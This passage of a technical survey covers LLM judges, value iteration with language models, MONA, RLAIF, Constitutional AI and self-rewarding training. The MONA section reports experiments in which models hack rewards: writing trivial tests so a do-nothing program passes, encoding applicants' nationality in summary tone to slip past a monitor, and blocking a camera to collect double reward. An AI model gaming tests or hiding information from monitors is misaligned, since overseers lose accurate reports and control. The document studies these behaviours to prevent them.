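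Long histories also cause practical problems. *The Pensieve Paradigm* (2026) describes how every action and tool output stays in the prompt, takes up part of a fixed context window, and eventually degrades the agent's performance. Most developers therefore cut old text or replace it with a summary. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* defines a good summary as one that keeps every difference between histories that affects future observations. With such a summary, two histories with different wording can share one state.

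A summary that omits relevant information merges situations that have different values. Suppose a shopping agent's notes record "two headsets viewed, neither suitable" but omit the request's delivery deadline. Whether the next headset is worth opening depends on the deadline, but the value function can assign only one value to these notes. Training will move that value towards an average over the merged histories, weighted by how often each occurs. When the policy changes, the weights change, and so does the "correct" value. Gordon's oscillating example, in which two paths share one penalty estimate, has the same cause.

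In conversation, the reward may also depend on the past. A reply that repeats an earlier question may look helpful on its own and still annoy the user, and a judge that reads only the last exchange can't detect the repetition. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the example of a chatbot whose user reacts to the entire conversation. Its method keeps a structured record of details such as the user's intent and the names mentioned so far, and updates it after every message.

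In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) tested how much history an agent needs by replacing the history with the output of a short Python program. After each step, the program combines its previous notes with the latest action and observation, and the agent sees only the new notes. A language model proposed variations of the program, and a genetic search kept those that still let the agent succeed while reading less. The best programs cut the agent's input by up to 71% in ALFWorld and up to 57% in ScienceWorld, a similar simulation of simple experiments. Success was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to +5.3, so the study found no loss.

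Even crude deletion can work. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko et al., 2025) compared ways of shortening a programming agent's history on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Hiding older tool outputs cost half as much as keeping everything, and solved about as many problems as using summaries written by a language model, sometimes slightly more. A programming agent can reopen a file if it needs the contents, so this result may not carry over to conversations or one-time events.

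Both studies measured whether an agent still acts well, which is an easier test to pass than whether a model can still estimate value. If the agent would take the same action after two different histories, a program can merge them in its notes without affecting success, even if the agent succeeds 90% of the time after one and 20% after the other. A value function that reads the merged notes can't tell the two histories apart. Chittepu and colleagues cite an older classification in which preserving the policy's choice of action is a weaker requirement than preserving the values of actions. They also define a sufficient state relative to one fixed agent, but in a self-improvement loop the agent changes every round, and a later version may need information missing from the notes.

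Restoring a clean state doesn't solve everything either. For *LUMINA*, Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026) built three simple games in which a program tracks the true state: shortening a list, searching a tree, and crossing a grid with holes. They told the agent the exact state at every step, with or without deleting the history. Their main models were versions of Qwen3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Whether the state information helped depended on the game and the model, while hints about the next step of a good plan helped consistently. The agents chose a correct action at most steps but still failed many tasks, because errors accumulate. If an agent is right 98% of the time and can't undo a mistake, it has only a 36% chance of getting through 50 steps.

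Mendes and Ritter use a separate value model for each position in an attempt, which is a partial repair of the same kind. In theory, a task with a fixed length needs one value function per time step, because the same page is worth less when fewer steps remain. Their models also read the earlier steps, so in principle they can recognise a product the agent has already opened.

### The best of a few proposals

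The Bellman update takes the maximum over all actions. A web page may offer dozens of links and a search box that accepts any text, so in practice a policy model proposes a few actions and the update takes the maximum over those. This introduces two errors, one that raises the value estimate and one that lowers it.

Considering only the actions the policy proposes can make values too low, because the best action may not be among them. If the policy has a 10% chance of proposing that action on each attempt, five independent attempts miss it 59% of the time. The resulting value describes what an agent can achieve by choosing among this policy's proposals. Training a better value model can't remove this limit, because it doesn't change the proposals. Mendes and Ritter reduced the problem by preventing the policy from proposing the same action twice.

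Taking the maximum over noisy estimates makes values too high, a bias that Thrun and Schwartz calculated. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-rated of five equally good options is overestimated by 0.116 on average. If the fitted value function reproduces this bias and each round adds new noise of the same size, the overestimate grows by 0.116 per round at γ = 1. After four rounds, it reaches 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1.

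Pages with more options are overrated by more, so the error can change the ranking of pages, which a uniform error would not do. With the same noise, the highest-rated of two equal options is overrated by 0.056, and the highest-rated of ten by 0.154. Lookahead is therefore biased towards pages with many similar options, such as long lists of search results, over pages with few.

Averaging repeated scores is a partial fix. Mendes and Ritter score each page five times, which would lower the excess from 0.116 to 0.052 if the errors were independent. But if an enthusiastic description inflates a product's score, it will do so in all five samples. Averaging leaves this error unchanged, and taking the maximum then selects the products with the most misleading descriptions.

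Fine-tuning a language model on the new values is not an averager (its predictions need not be weighted averages of the training values), so value iteration isn't guaranteed to converge. Mendes and Ritter start each round from the original weights, which keeps damage to the weights from accumulating, but errors in the scores can still accumulate.

### Environments that can't be rewound

To compare five actions from the same page, an agent has to return to that page after trying each one. *Approximate Dynamic Programming* ranks environments by how freely they allow such returns. The most permissive are programs that can recreate any situation exactly, including the random numbers. Simulators in the next group can start from any state but produce varying results. A robot in a laboratory can usually return only to a fixed starting position. In the most restrictive environments, an agent gets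 one continuous stream of experience and can't go back.

When writing text, a language model can return to any earlier point and try a different continuation, which is an advantage over most problems in classical reinforcement learning. An agent in the simulated WebShop can do the same. On a live website, an agent would often have to start over and repeat its earlier clicks. Trying five actions at each of four successive pages would then take 5 + 10 + 15 + 20 = 50 clicks, compared with four for a single visit. Repeating the clicks works only if they had no lasting effect the first time and the site hasn't changed since.

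Self-taught lookahead also tries each action just once, which is enough only if the result is always the same. Suppose that each of five links leads to an ideal page (value 1) with a probability of 10% and otherwise to a useless one (value 0). Each link is then worth 0.1. With one try each, at least one link succeeds 41% of the time and sets the target to 1, so the average target is 0.41, about four times the true value. The repeated runs in Munos and Szepesvári's procedure avoid most of this error, but on a real site they would multiply the number of clicks again.

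### Ratings that are not expected returns

A value is the average of future rewards, so arithmetic on values makes sense, but a language model's ratings may express only an order. In the Game of 24, the ratings "impossible", "likely" and "sure" stand for the numbers 0.001, 1 and 20. Mendes and Ritter took these numbers from Tree of Thoughts, describe them as ad hoc, and use them only as labels.

Labels are good enough in the puzzle because γ is 1, each action has one certain result, and there are no rewards along the way. Under these conditions, the update only compares scores to find the maximum, so any other numbers in the same order would lead to the same choices.

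The exact numbers matter as soon as one condition fails. If a move led to a "sure" or an "impossible" position with equal probability, its average would be about 10, ten times the score of a "likely" position, and nothing about the puzzle justifies that ratio. Discounting a "sure" position by 0.9 likewise gives 18, which matches no label. WebShop's scale isn't a probability either, although it looks more like one. In its instructions, 6 means a "high" likelihood of leading to the right purchase and 8 means a "very high" one. Averaging five such scores treats the step from 2 to 4 as equal to the step from 8 to 10, although the descriptions give no basis for that.

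Developers can turn a model's ratings into forecasts by training it on observed results, as Shan and colleagues did with their written-out critic. This training requires a true reward for at least some of the tasks.

### An evaluator that changes with the policy

Value iteration applies the same update in every round. The estimates change, but the rewards and transitions don't, so there is a fixed target for the estimates to approach. Mendes and Ritter keep part of this setup fixed by never training the policy. When a single network both writes and evaluates answers, any update that changes its answers can also change how it evaluates them.

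Value iteration can track an evaluator that changes slowly. Suppose the evaluator's scores for finished work move by at most 0.01 per round and γ is 0.9. Each round cuts the existing error to 90% of its size and adds at most 0.01, so in the long run the values lag behind the current scores by at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. But nothing limits how far the scores move in total. After 50 rounds they may have shifted by 0.5, and the values will closely track scores that are now wrong. Freezing the evaluator removes this drift, but the policy then moves towards kinds of answers on which nobody has tested the evaluator.

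### Approval instead of later outcomes

All of these methods pass information from later states back to earlier ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a method that does not, called *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA). An overseer, either a person or a model, predicts how useful each step will be for the rest of the task. Training rewards the step according to that prediction, regardless of what happens afterwards.

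In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action in a state s maximises the immediate reward plus the expected later rewards. MONA replaces the second part:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\right].$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The approval takes the place of γV(s′) in the Bellman update, so this kind of overseer is a value function, but it isn't trained on the agent's later rewards or on its own later estimates.

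The purpose is to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent prepares a trick in one step and collects an undeserved reward for it in a later one. If later rewards aren't used to train the earlier step, training doesn't reinforce the preparation. This works even if the overseer wouldn't recognise the trick.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. The researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it was too good for training to improve it. Another copy of the model graded the tests for correctness, but not for whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training passed the reward for the program back to the test-writing step, and the model learned to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times,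 using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on hidden tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did better on them.

In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that the applicant's nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while income minus expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ordinary training, the model exceeded that limit without alerting the monitor, because it had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English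 applicants than for Welsh ones. With MONA, the model averaged about 0.4, and changing the nationality in an application didn't affect its decisions.

In one run, a sign error made the monitor reward mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, but the model still hid the nationality in the tone of the summary. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began. If so, the penalty didn't cause the concealment.

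The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push in both and collect two rewards. This test used value iteration and limited how many steps ahead the agent could plan. The agent pushed in a single box as intended when it planned one step ahead and received the overseer's approval, but it learned to block the camera when the limit was longer. In a version with a neural network, the agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7% after ordinary training, compared with 0% and 99.9% after MONA. MONA also corrected a network that initially blocked the camera every time.

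These are small tests of a specific claim. The language tasks had only two steps, and the researchers designed all three environments so that a hack was available. In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from the value function of a policy that already did the right thing, which a developer wouldn't have for a new problem. Some planning limits still gave good behaviour without hacking when the approval was noisy, but a developer would need to be able to detect the hacking to find such a limit.

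The source of the approval was crucial. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried giving the summary to a frozen copy of the model and using the reward for that copy's decision as the approval. The hacking came back, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy. VinePPO similarly estimates values from the model's own completions. Such completions are the most accurate way to forecast the measured reward, so they are useful when that reward is correct, as in mathematics with known answers. If the measured reward is wrong, an accurate forecast passes the error on to every earlier step.

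MONA's main drawback is weaker performance. The quality of the policy depends on the quality of the approval, and Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about this. If the approval equals the value of the next state under the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the value under some expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as that expert from every state. The second result corresponds to one round of policy iteration, so MONA can surpass the overseer's own way of doing the task, but it doesn't keep improving through further rounds as AlphaZero does. AlphaGo, an earlier Go program from DeepMind, once played a move that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would probably not learn such a move, since no human overseer would have approved of it.

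Errors in the approval do less damage than errors in fitted value iteration because no later round builds on them. If the approval is based on values that are off by at most ε, Singh and Yee's bound for a single estimate applies, with one factor of 1/(1−γ). This assumes that the overseer is trying to forecast the true reward.

MONA doesn't stop a model from cheating within a single step, for example by writing a program that contains the expected test results. The model is also still rewarded for making each step look good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommended combining MONA with better oversight. In 2025, they advised against using it for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in them.

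Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. He trained two simple classifiers to predict intended and hacked behaviour, and used the difference between their outputs as approval. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Training was also far too short to be conclusive, at no more than 3,072 steps instead of about a million, and most settings had only one run. It remains open whether a learned overseer can be good enough to train the agent to do the task without also training it to exploit the overseer's mistakes.

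| Assumption of value iteration | What takes its place | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The task supplies a true reward | The model's scores for finished states | Values converge to the model's opinion, including its mistakes |
| States are Markov and recur | The full history, or a summary of it | Histories almost never repeat, and summaries can merge states with different values |
| The maximum covers all actions | The best of a few proposals | Noise makes values too high, and missing actions make them too low |
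| The fit never expands differences | Fine-tuning | No guarantee of convergence |
| A simulator can restart anywhere and repeat an action | Replayed clicks, with one try per action | High cost on live websites, and lucky results count as typical |
| Values are expected returns | Ratings on a verbal scale | The order may be right, but averages and discounts have no clear meaning |
| The reward stays the same | An evaluator that training changes | Values follow a moving target |
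| Later rewards affect earlier steps | In MONA, an overseer's approval | No incentive for multi-step hacks, but also no strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate |

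## How does a model's verdict become a reward for training?

The methods described so far estimate the value of unfinished work. In most training that uses a language model as an evaluator, a judge grades the policy's finished answer, so no forecast is needed. But the judge produces text, and a training algorithm needs numbers or labelled pairs. Methods for converting the text differ in how much of the judge's information and how much of its noise they keep.

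### Getting a number out of a judge

The most direct way is to prompt for a score. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, asked a model to rate an answer from 1 to 10, but they didn't use the number it would have written. They took the probability that the model gave to each possible score and computed the average,

$$s(y|x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\,|\,y,x),$$

which they then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A judge that gives 60% to a 7 and 40% to an 8 produces 7.4. Two answers that would both have received a written 7 can therefore still get different rewards.

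The judge can also compare two answers. Lee and colleagues number them 1 and 2 in the prompt and use the probabilities of those two tokens as the verdict. The order affects the result, especially with small judges, so they ask again with the order reversed and average the two verdicts. If answer A gets 80% when it comes first and 50% when second, its label is 65%. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) instead uses a prompt with instructions to ignore the answers' order, their length and the assistants' names, which helps only if the judge can comply.

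Having the judge write a critique before its verdict often helps a little. When Lee and colleagues tested this on summaries, their judge's agreement with human labels rose from 76.1% to 77.5%. People agree with each other on such summaries 73 to 77% of the time, although Lee and colleagues' test used only the clearer cases. Putting example verdicts in the prompt lowered agreement, from 77.4% with none to 69.8% with eight.

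A *rubric* divides the verdict into separate items. AI feedback began with pairwise comparisons, and Lambert describes rubrics as a later extension to tasks without automatically checkable answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model writes a rubric for each question using a reference answer. The model labels each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and gives it a weight. For a question about chest pain, the rubric might list advice to call an ambulance as essential and brevity as optional.

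*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) applies rubrics to agents that research a question and write a report. The judge scores each item from 0 to 4, and the rubric reward is the weighted average

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of item i and $s_i$ is its score divided by 4. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 and scores of 4, 2 and 0, the reward is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0)/6 ≈ 0.67. It makes up half of the total reward, and the rest depends on format, citations and the use of search.

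In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), some rubric items don't need the judge's opinion, so the judge only copies out the relevant value and a program scores it. For the other items, the judge writes a short rationale and gives a credit of 0, 0.5 or 1. The policy can also write its own rubric, but it could then earn reward by choosing trivial items, so *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) also scores each answer against a rubric from an outside dataset.

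### Turning verdicts into new weights

The simplest way to train on these verdicts is to use the scores directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. Many researchers instead train a separate reward model on a large set of verdicts, so they don't have to run the judge during reinforcement learning. Others keep only the best and worst answers to each prompt and train on these pairs with DPO. This discards the size of the gap between the two scores.

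All these routes usually pursue the goal behind DPO, a high reward with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}).$$

Here $D_{KL}$, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average of log(π/$\pi_{ref}$) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the policy equals the reference model and grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that the reference model rarely gives. The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kinds on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety, since the policy could otherwise give one high-scoring answer every time.

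The solution, as in the derivation of DPO, is $\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80% of the time, and the judge scores A at 0.9 and B at 0.6. The formula multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.3/\beta}$, which raises A's probability to 25% at β = 1, 40% at β = 0.3, and 83% at β = 0.1. If the judge scored every answer too high by the same amount, these probabilities would not change. An answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score.

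DPO approaches this solution by training on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov and colleagues show that each update gives more weight to pairs the model ranks incorrectly. When they removed this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

In a loop, the reference model often changes too. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version that resets the reference to the current model in every round, though its reward is the log-probability the model assigns to its own answer rather than a judge's verdict. With such resets, the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but not in total. If the judge's scores stay the same, the exponent grows from r/β to Tr/β after T rounds. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore bring answer A to 83%, the same as one round at β = 0.1.

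### A problem with only one step

When the whole answer counts as a single action, the term γV(s′) disappears from the Bellman update, and the training target for an answer is its score. This one-step problem is called a *contextual bandit*. It involves no bootstrapping, so errors can't accumulate from one value estimate to the next as they do in fitted value iteration. Picking the highest-scored of several answers still favours those that the judge overrates, but the inflated score doesn't become part of another state's target.

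Training on a judge's scores resembles the improvement step of policy iteration. The judge scores answers from the current policy, and training shifts probability towards the ones it scores higher. If the optimisation is exact, the average score can't fall below the reference model's. The policy could stay identical to the reference model and incur no penalty for diverging from it, so the best policy must score at least as well.

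This guarantee applies only to the judge's score. Policy iteration evaluates a policy by its true return, but here the evaluation is a model's judgment, and the policy directly learns any mistakes in it.

### Replacing human labels

In 2022, developers usually trained a chatbot's reward model to imitate tens of thousands of human comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022), from Anthropic, replaced the comparisons about harm with 16 short written principles, called a constitution.

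In their first stage, which uses no rewards, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt meant to provoke harmful behaviour, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. The model then criticises its answer according to a randomly drawn principle and rewrites it, four times in all. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers to about 183,000 such prompts, along with ordinary helpful answers. The critiques often contained mistakes or exaggerations, but the rewritten answers were still generally less harmful. For large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference.

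In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. A separate model then answers a multiple-choice question about which is less harmful, again according to a randomly drawn principle. Its probabilities for options A and B become the label. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on about 183,000 of these labels and 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning.

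Using the judge's probabilities as labels worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. When the judge reasoned in writing first, however, its probabilities were almost always close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give extreme responses. It helped to limit the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, so that a verdict of 0.99 counted as 0.6.

Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human feedback about both harm and helpfulness. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the workers were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. Too much training made the model produce stock reassurances, an early sign that it was learning to satisfy the reward model.

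Lee and colleagues at Google directly compared a policy trained on human preference labels with one trained on labels from a larger general-purpose model. People judged the results. For summaries, they preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the starting model 71% of the time, and the one trained on human labels 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much. In a harmlessness test, people rated 88% of answers from the policy trained on AI labels as harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model.

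The judge didn't have to be stronger than the policy. A judge the same size as the policy agreed with human labels on only 62.7% of summaries, compared with 78.0% for the large judge. People still preferred the policy trained on the small judge's labels to the starting model 68% of the time. Lee and colleagues then left out the reward model and used the small judge's 1-to-10 scores directly as the reward. The resulting policy won 74% of comparisons with the starting model and 60% with the policy trained through a reward model.

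They suggest that the reward model had become stale because it had learned from the starting policy's answers, and the policy had since changed. Scoring answers one at a time also avoids the order effect, which was strongest in small judges. In the dialogue task, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and the trained policy won 66% of the time. This is a clear case of a model improving from its own verdicts, although it covers only one round of training and the judge was not updated.

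### One model in both roles

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, let the judge change along with the policy. They started from Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model write evaluations of answers that people had already ranked, and kept those that agreed with the human ranking. The result is the first model in the series, $M_1$. Each later round has five steps:

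1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts in the style of the original ones.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model judges each answer three times, and the average is its score.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair. If all scores are equal, the prompt drops out.
5. DPO on these pairs produces the next model.

If the four answers have average scores of 4.3, 4.0, 3.7 and 2.7, the first and last form the pair and the other two go unused. Training only on the good answers didn't help.

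The judging prompt uses an additive five-point scale. An answer earns one point for being relevant, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. It earns a fourth for being clear, well organised and written from the perspective of an AI assistant, and a fifth for being expert with nothing superfluous. The judge writes a justification of up to 100 words, then gives the total score. Before any training on judging, the model ranked pairs of answers in the same order as people 65.1% of the time with this prompt, but only 26.6% of the time with another five-point scale that described levels of quality. A figure so far below 50% suggests that many pairs received equal scores.

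Yuan and colleagues report three iterations, but they count the supervised start as the first. The table therefore shows two rounds of self-rewarding.

| | $M_1$ (supervised) | $M_2$ | $M_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School mathematics problems solved (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
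| Average length of answers, relative to $M_1$ | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

GPT-4 judged the wins in the first row, and language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so the growing length of the answers may explain part of the gain. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and also found a gain. However, the model did not get better at school mathematics.

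The judge improved even though the later rounds contained no new examples of judging. Most of the gain still came from the human-ranked examples, which raised agreement by 13.6 percentage points, while the two self-rewarding rounds added another 3.0. The researchers also used another outside model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training in each round.

### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) is motivated by the concern that a judge will soon limit the policy's improvement if it gets better only as a by-product of training. In addition to answering and judging, the model acts as a *meta-judge*, comparing two of its own judgments of the same answer and picking the more accurate one.

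Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes seven answers per prompt and judges each one 11 times. To train the judge, the method selects the answer whose 11 scores vary most. A meta-judge compares the judgments of that answer in pairs, in both orders, and a rating system like the one used for chess players ranks them from the results. The best and worst judgments form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on both judgment pairs and answer pairs. To keep answers from getting longer, the method chooses the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the winner and the longest of the low-scoring ones as the loser.

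The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The model scored 22.9% before fine-tuning and 25.5% after fine-tuning on the human-ranked judging examples from Yuan and colleagues.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding with length control | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| The same with a meta-judge | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The final four-point lead is weaker evidence for the meta-judge than it seems. The lead was only 0.6 points after three rounds. Most of the final lead appeared in the fourth round, when the method no longer trained the judge directly and the two versions used different length settings. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder questions, the final scores were 29.1% and 27.3%, each with a margin of error of about two points.

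The researchers stopped training the judge after two rounds because the meta-judge had become biased toward higher scores. It chose the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time at first, and 98% of the time after one round of training. As a result, the judge learned to give higher scores. Its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good answers from better ones.

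### Trusting verdicts that stay the same

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, try to limit the damage from unreliable verdicts. Judging prompts performed badly with their models of about 7 billion parameters, so they used the reward implicit in DPO instead of written verdicts. This reward, log $\pi_t(y|x)$ − log $\pi_0(y|x)$, measures how much more probable an answer is under the current model than under the original one.

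In each round, the current model and its predecessor both rank five answers to every prompt by this reward. If the two rankings disagree about a pair, neither answer is clearly better. Five answers make ten pairs, and if the rankings agree on eight of them, the consistency C is 0.8. Wang and colleagues average C over all prompts and minimise

$$C \cdot L(\text{best over worst}) + (1-C)\cdot L(\text{worst over best}),$$

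where L is the DPO loss. At C = 1, this is ordinary DPO. At C = 0.5, the two terms balance and the model learns to treat both answers as equally good. Because C is an average, it weakens the lesson of the whole round and doesn't single out the doubtful pairs.

On five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, Llama-3 averaged 80.2% after supervised training. Two rounds of CREAM raised this to 83.4%, compared with 80.7% for two rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. The weaker Llama-2 fell from 49.4% to 40.1% with ordinary self-rewarding but rose to 50.5% with CREAM. Replacing the measured consistency C with a constant chosen by trial and error gave 50.0% for Llama-2 and 81.3% for Llama-3. For Llama-2, almost all of the gain over ordinary self-rewarding therefore came from weakening the labels, and measuring consistency added little.

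A model's verdicts can be consistent and still wrong. Under CREAM, the consistency C between successive rounds rose to 0.92, but the model ranked at most about 70% of test pairs correctly. An external reward model with access to the correct answers raised Llama-2's score to 59.4%, far above any score it reached on its own.

### Judging each step

Yuan and colleagues saw little progress in mathematics, where one score for a long solution doesn't show which step went wrong. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the model compare individual steps. At each point in a solution, the model proposes six next steps and judges them in pairs. The steps with the most and fewest wins become a DPO pair, and the solution continues from the winner.

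GPT-4o's preferences between steps agreed with people's judgments 88% of the time, while its scores for whole solutions agreed only 32% of the time. The step comparisons used both shorter text and a pairwise format, so the test doesn't show which change led to the higher agreement.

A model that judges unfinished solutions is similar to a value function. But training uses its verdict on each step directly as the signal and never adjusts that verdict using later ones, so there is still no bootstrapping.

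Zhang and colleagues started from models specialised in mathematics and, after supervised training, ran three rounds of training that rewarded either individual steps or whole answers based on a model's judgments. With step judgments, the 72-billion-parameter model's average over six benchmarks went from 55.9% before the first round to 59.4%, 59.3% and 60.6% after each successive round. With whole-answer judgments, it went from 57.1% to 58.7%, 58.5% and 55.8%. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 4.4 points with step judgments and 1.2 with whole-answer judgments.

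These averages give small tests as much weight as large ones. Two of the six benchmarks are competitions with only 30 and 40 problems. Eight more correct answers on those two account for about four fifths of the larger model's gain from judging steps. Three more wrong answers on them account for the whole decline under the other method. Smaller gains on the other four benchmarks support the result, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The judge's accuracy on 500 test comparisons was 95.6% both before the first round and after the last.

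### Anchors in laboratory practice

Each of these loops has an *anchor*, outside information that ties the judge's verdicts to what people want or to what is correct. In recent work at AI companies, the anchor is often a written standard or a set of tasks with checkable results.

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, combined a model's verdicts with verifiable results when training Kimi K2 in 2025. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, the model acts as a critic and compares pairs of its own answers using written rubrics. Moonshot also keeps training the critic on tasks with verifiable results. Moonshot hopes that learning to recognise correct answers on these tasks will also make the critic a better judge of answers that can't be checked.

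*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a loop for mathematical proofs, which have no final number to compare with an answer key. DeepSeek trained a verifier to find and explain errors in a proof, starting from expert-graded proofs, and used the verifier's grades to reward the model that writes proofs. A verifier rewarded only for correct grades could justify a correct low grade with an invented error. DeepSeek therefore added a *meta-verification* step, which resembles the meta-judge but checks a factual question, whether the reported errors exist.

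The proof writer also learns to check its own work and fix problems before submitting it. As its proofs improve, they become harder to grade, so DeepSeek spends more computation on verifying them and uses the results as new training labels for the verifier. The writer and verifier improve in turn, and after the initial expert grades, the process needs no more human labels.

Anthropic still relies on written principles, but its January 2026 constitution for Claude replaced a list of separate rules with explanations of why the models should act in certain ways. Claude uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible answers. The judge now has to interpret a long text instead of applying one short principle at a time, as it did in 2022. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how the rankings become rewards or whether the model that produces them stays frozen.

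| Method | Anchor | Judge during training |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Written principles for harm, human labels for helpfulness | Frozen |
| RLAIF | Instructions and the judge's earlier training | Frozen |
| Self-rewarding | Judging examples that match human rankings | Changes with the policy |
| Meta-Rewarding | The same kind of examples | Trained directly for two rounds |
| CREAM | 3,400 human-annotated examples for the starting model | Changes with the policy |
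| Process-based self-rewarding | Human-labelled steps, with explanations by OpenAI's o1 | Changes with the policy |
| Kimi K2 | Written rubrics and checkable tasks | Trained directly |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Expert grades, later automatic labels | Trained in alternation with the policy |

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of freezing the judge. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety prompts and treated GPT-5's verdicts as correct. At the start, the model's verdicts agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. Three rounds of self-rewarding raised the quality of its answers from 89.9% to 92.2%.

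The researchers then reversed 15% of the correct verdicts, which lowered agreement to 72.1%. Both versions of the experiment began with the same update on these corrupted labels. By the third round, quality had fallen by a further 12.8 points when the judge changed with the policy, but by only 0.1 points when it was frozen. Freezing the judge kept the damage from growing but didn't repair the damage from the first update.

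## Why should a model learn anything from its own judgments?

A self-rewarding loop without an anchor is a single network that writes answers, scores them and trains on the scores. Apart from the prompts, everything in those scores comes from the network's own weights. According to the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, processing data can't add information about the world. Yet models trained on their own judgments do improve at many tasks. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) starts from this apparent contradiction.

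The inequality limits how much information there is, but not how easily anyone can use it. The number 8,633 fully determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, yet most people would need a while to find them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to mathematics. A well-posed problem already determines its answer, so training can't add information about the answer, but it can make it easier for the model to compute. This argument fails for a question about a minor poet's birthplace, because the question doesn't determine the answer. If the fact is missing from the weights as well, self-training can't supply it.

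### Is checking easier than answering?

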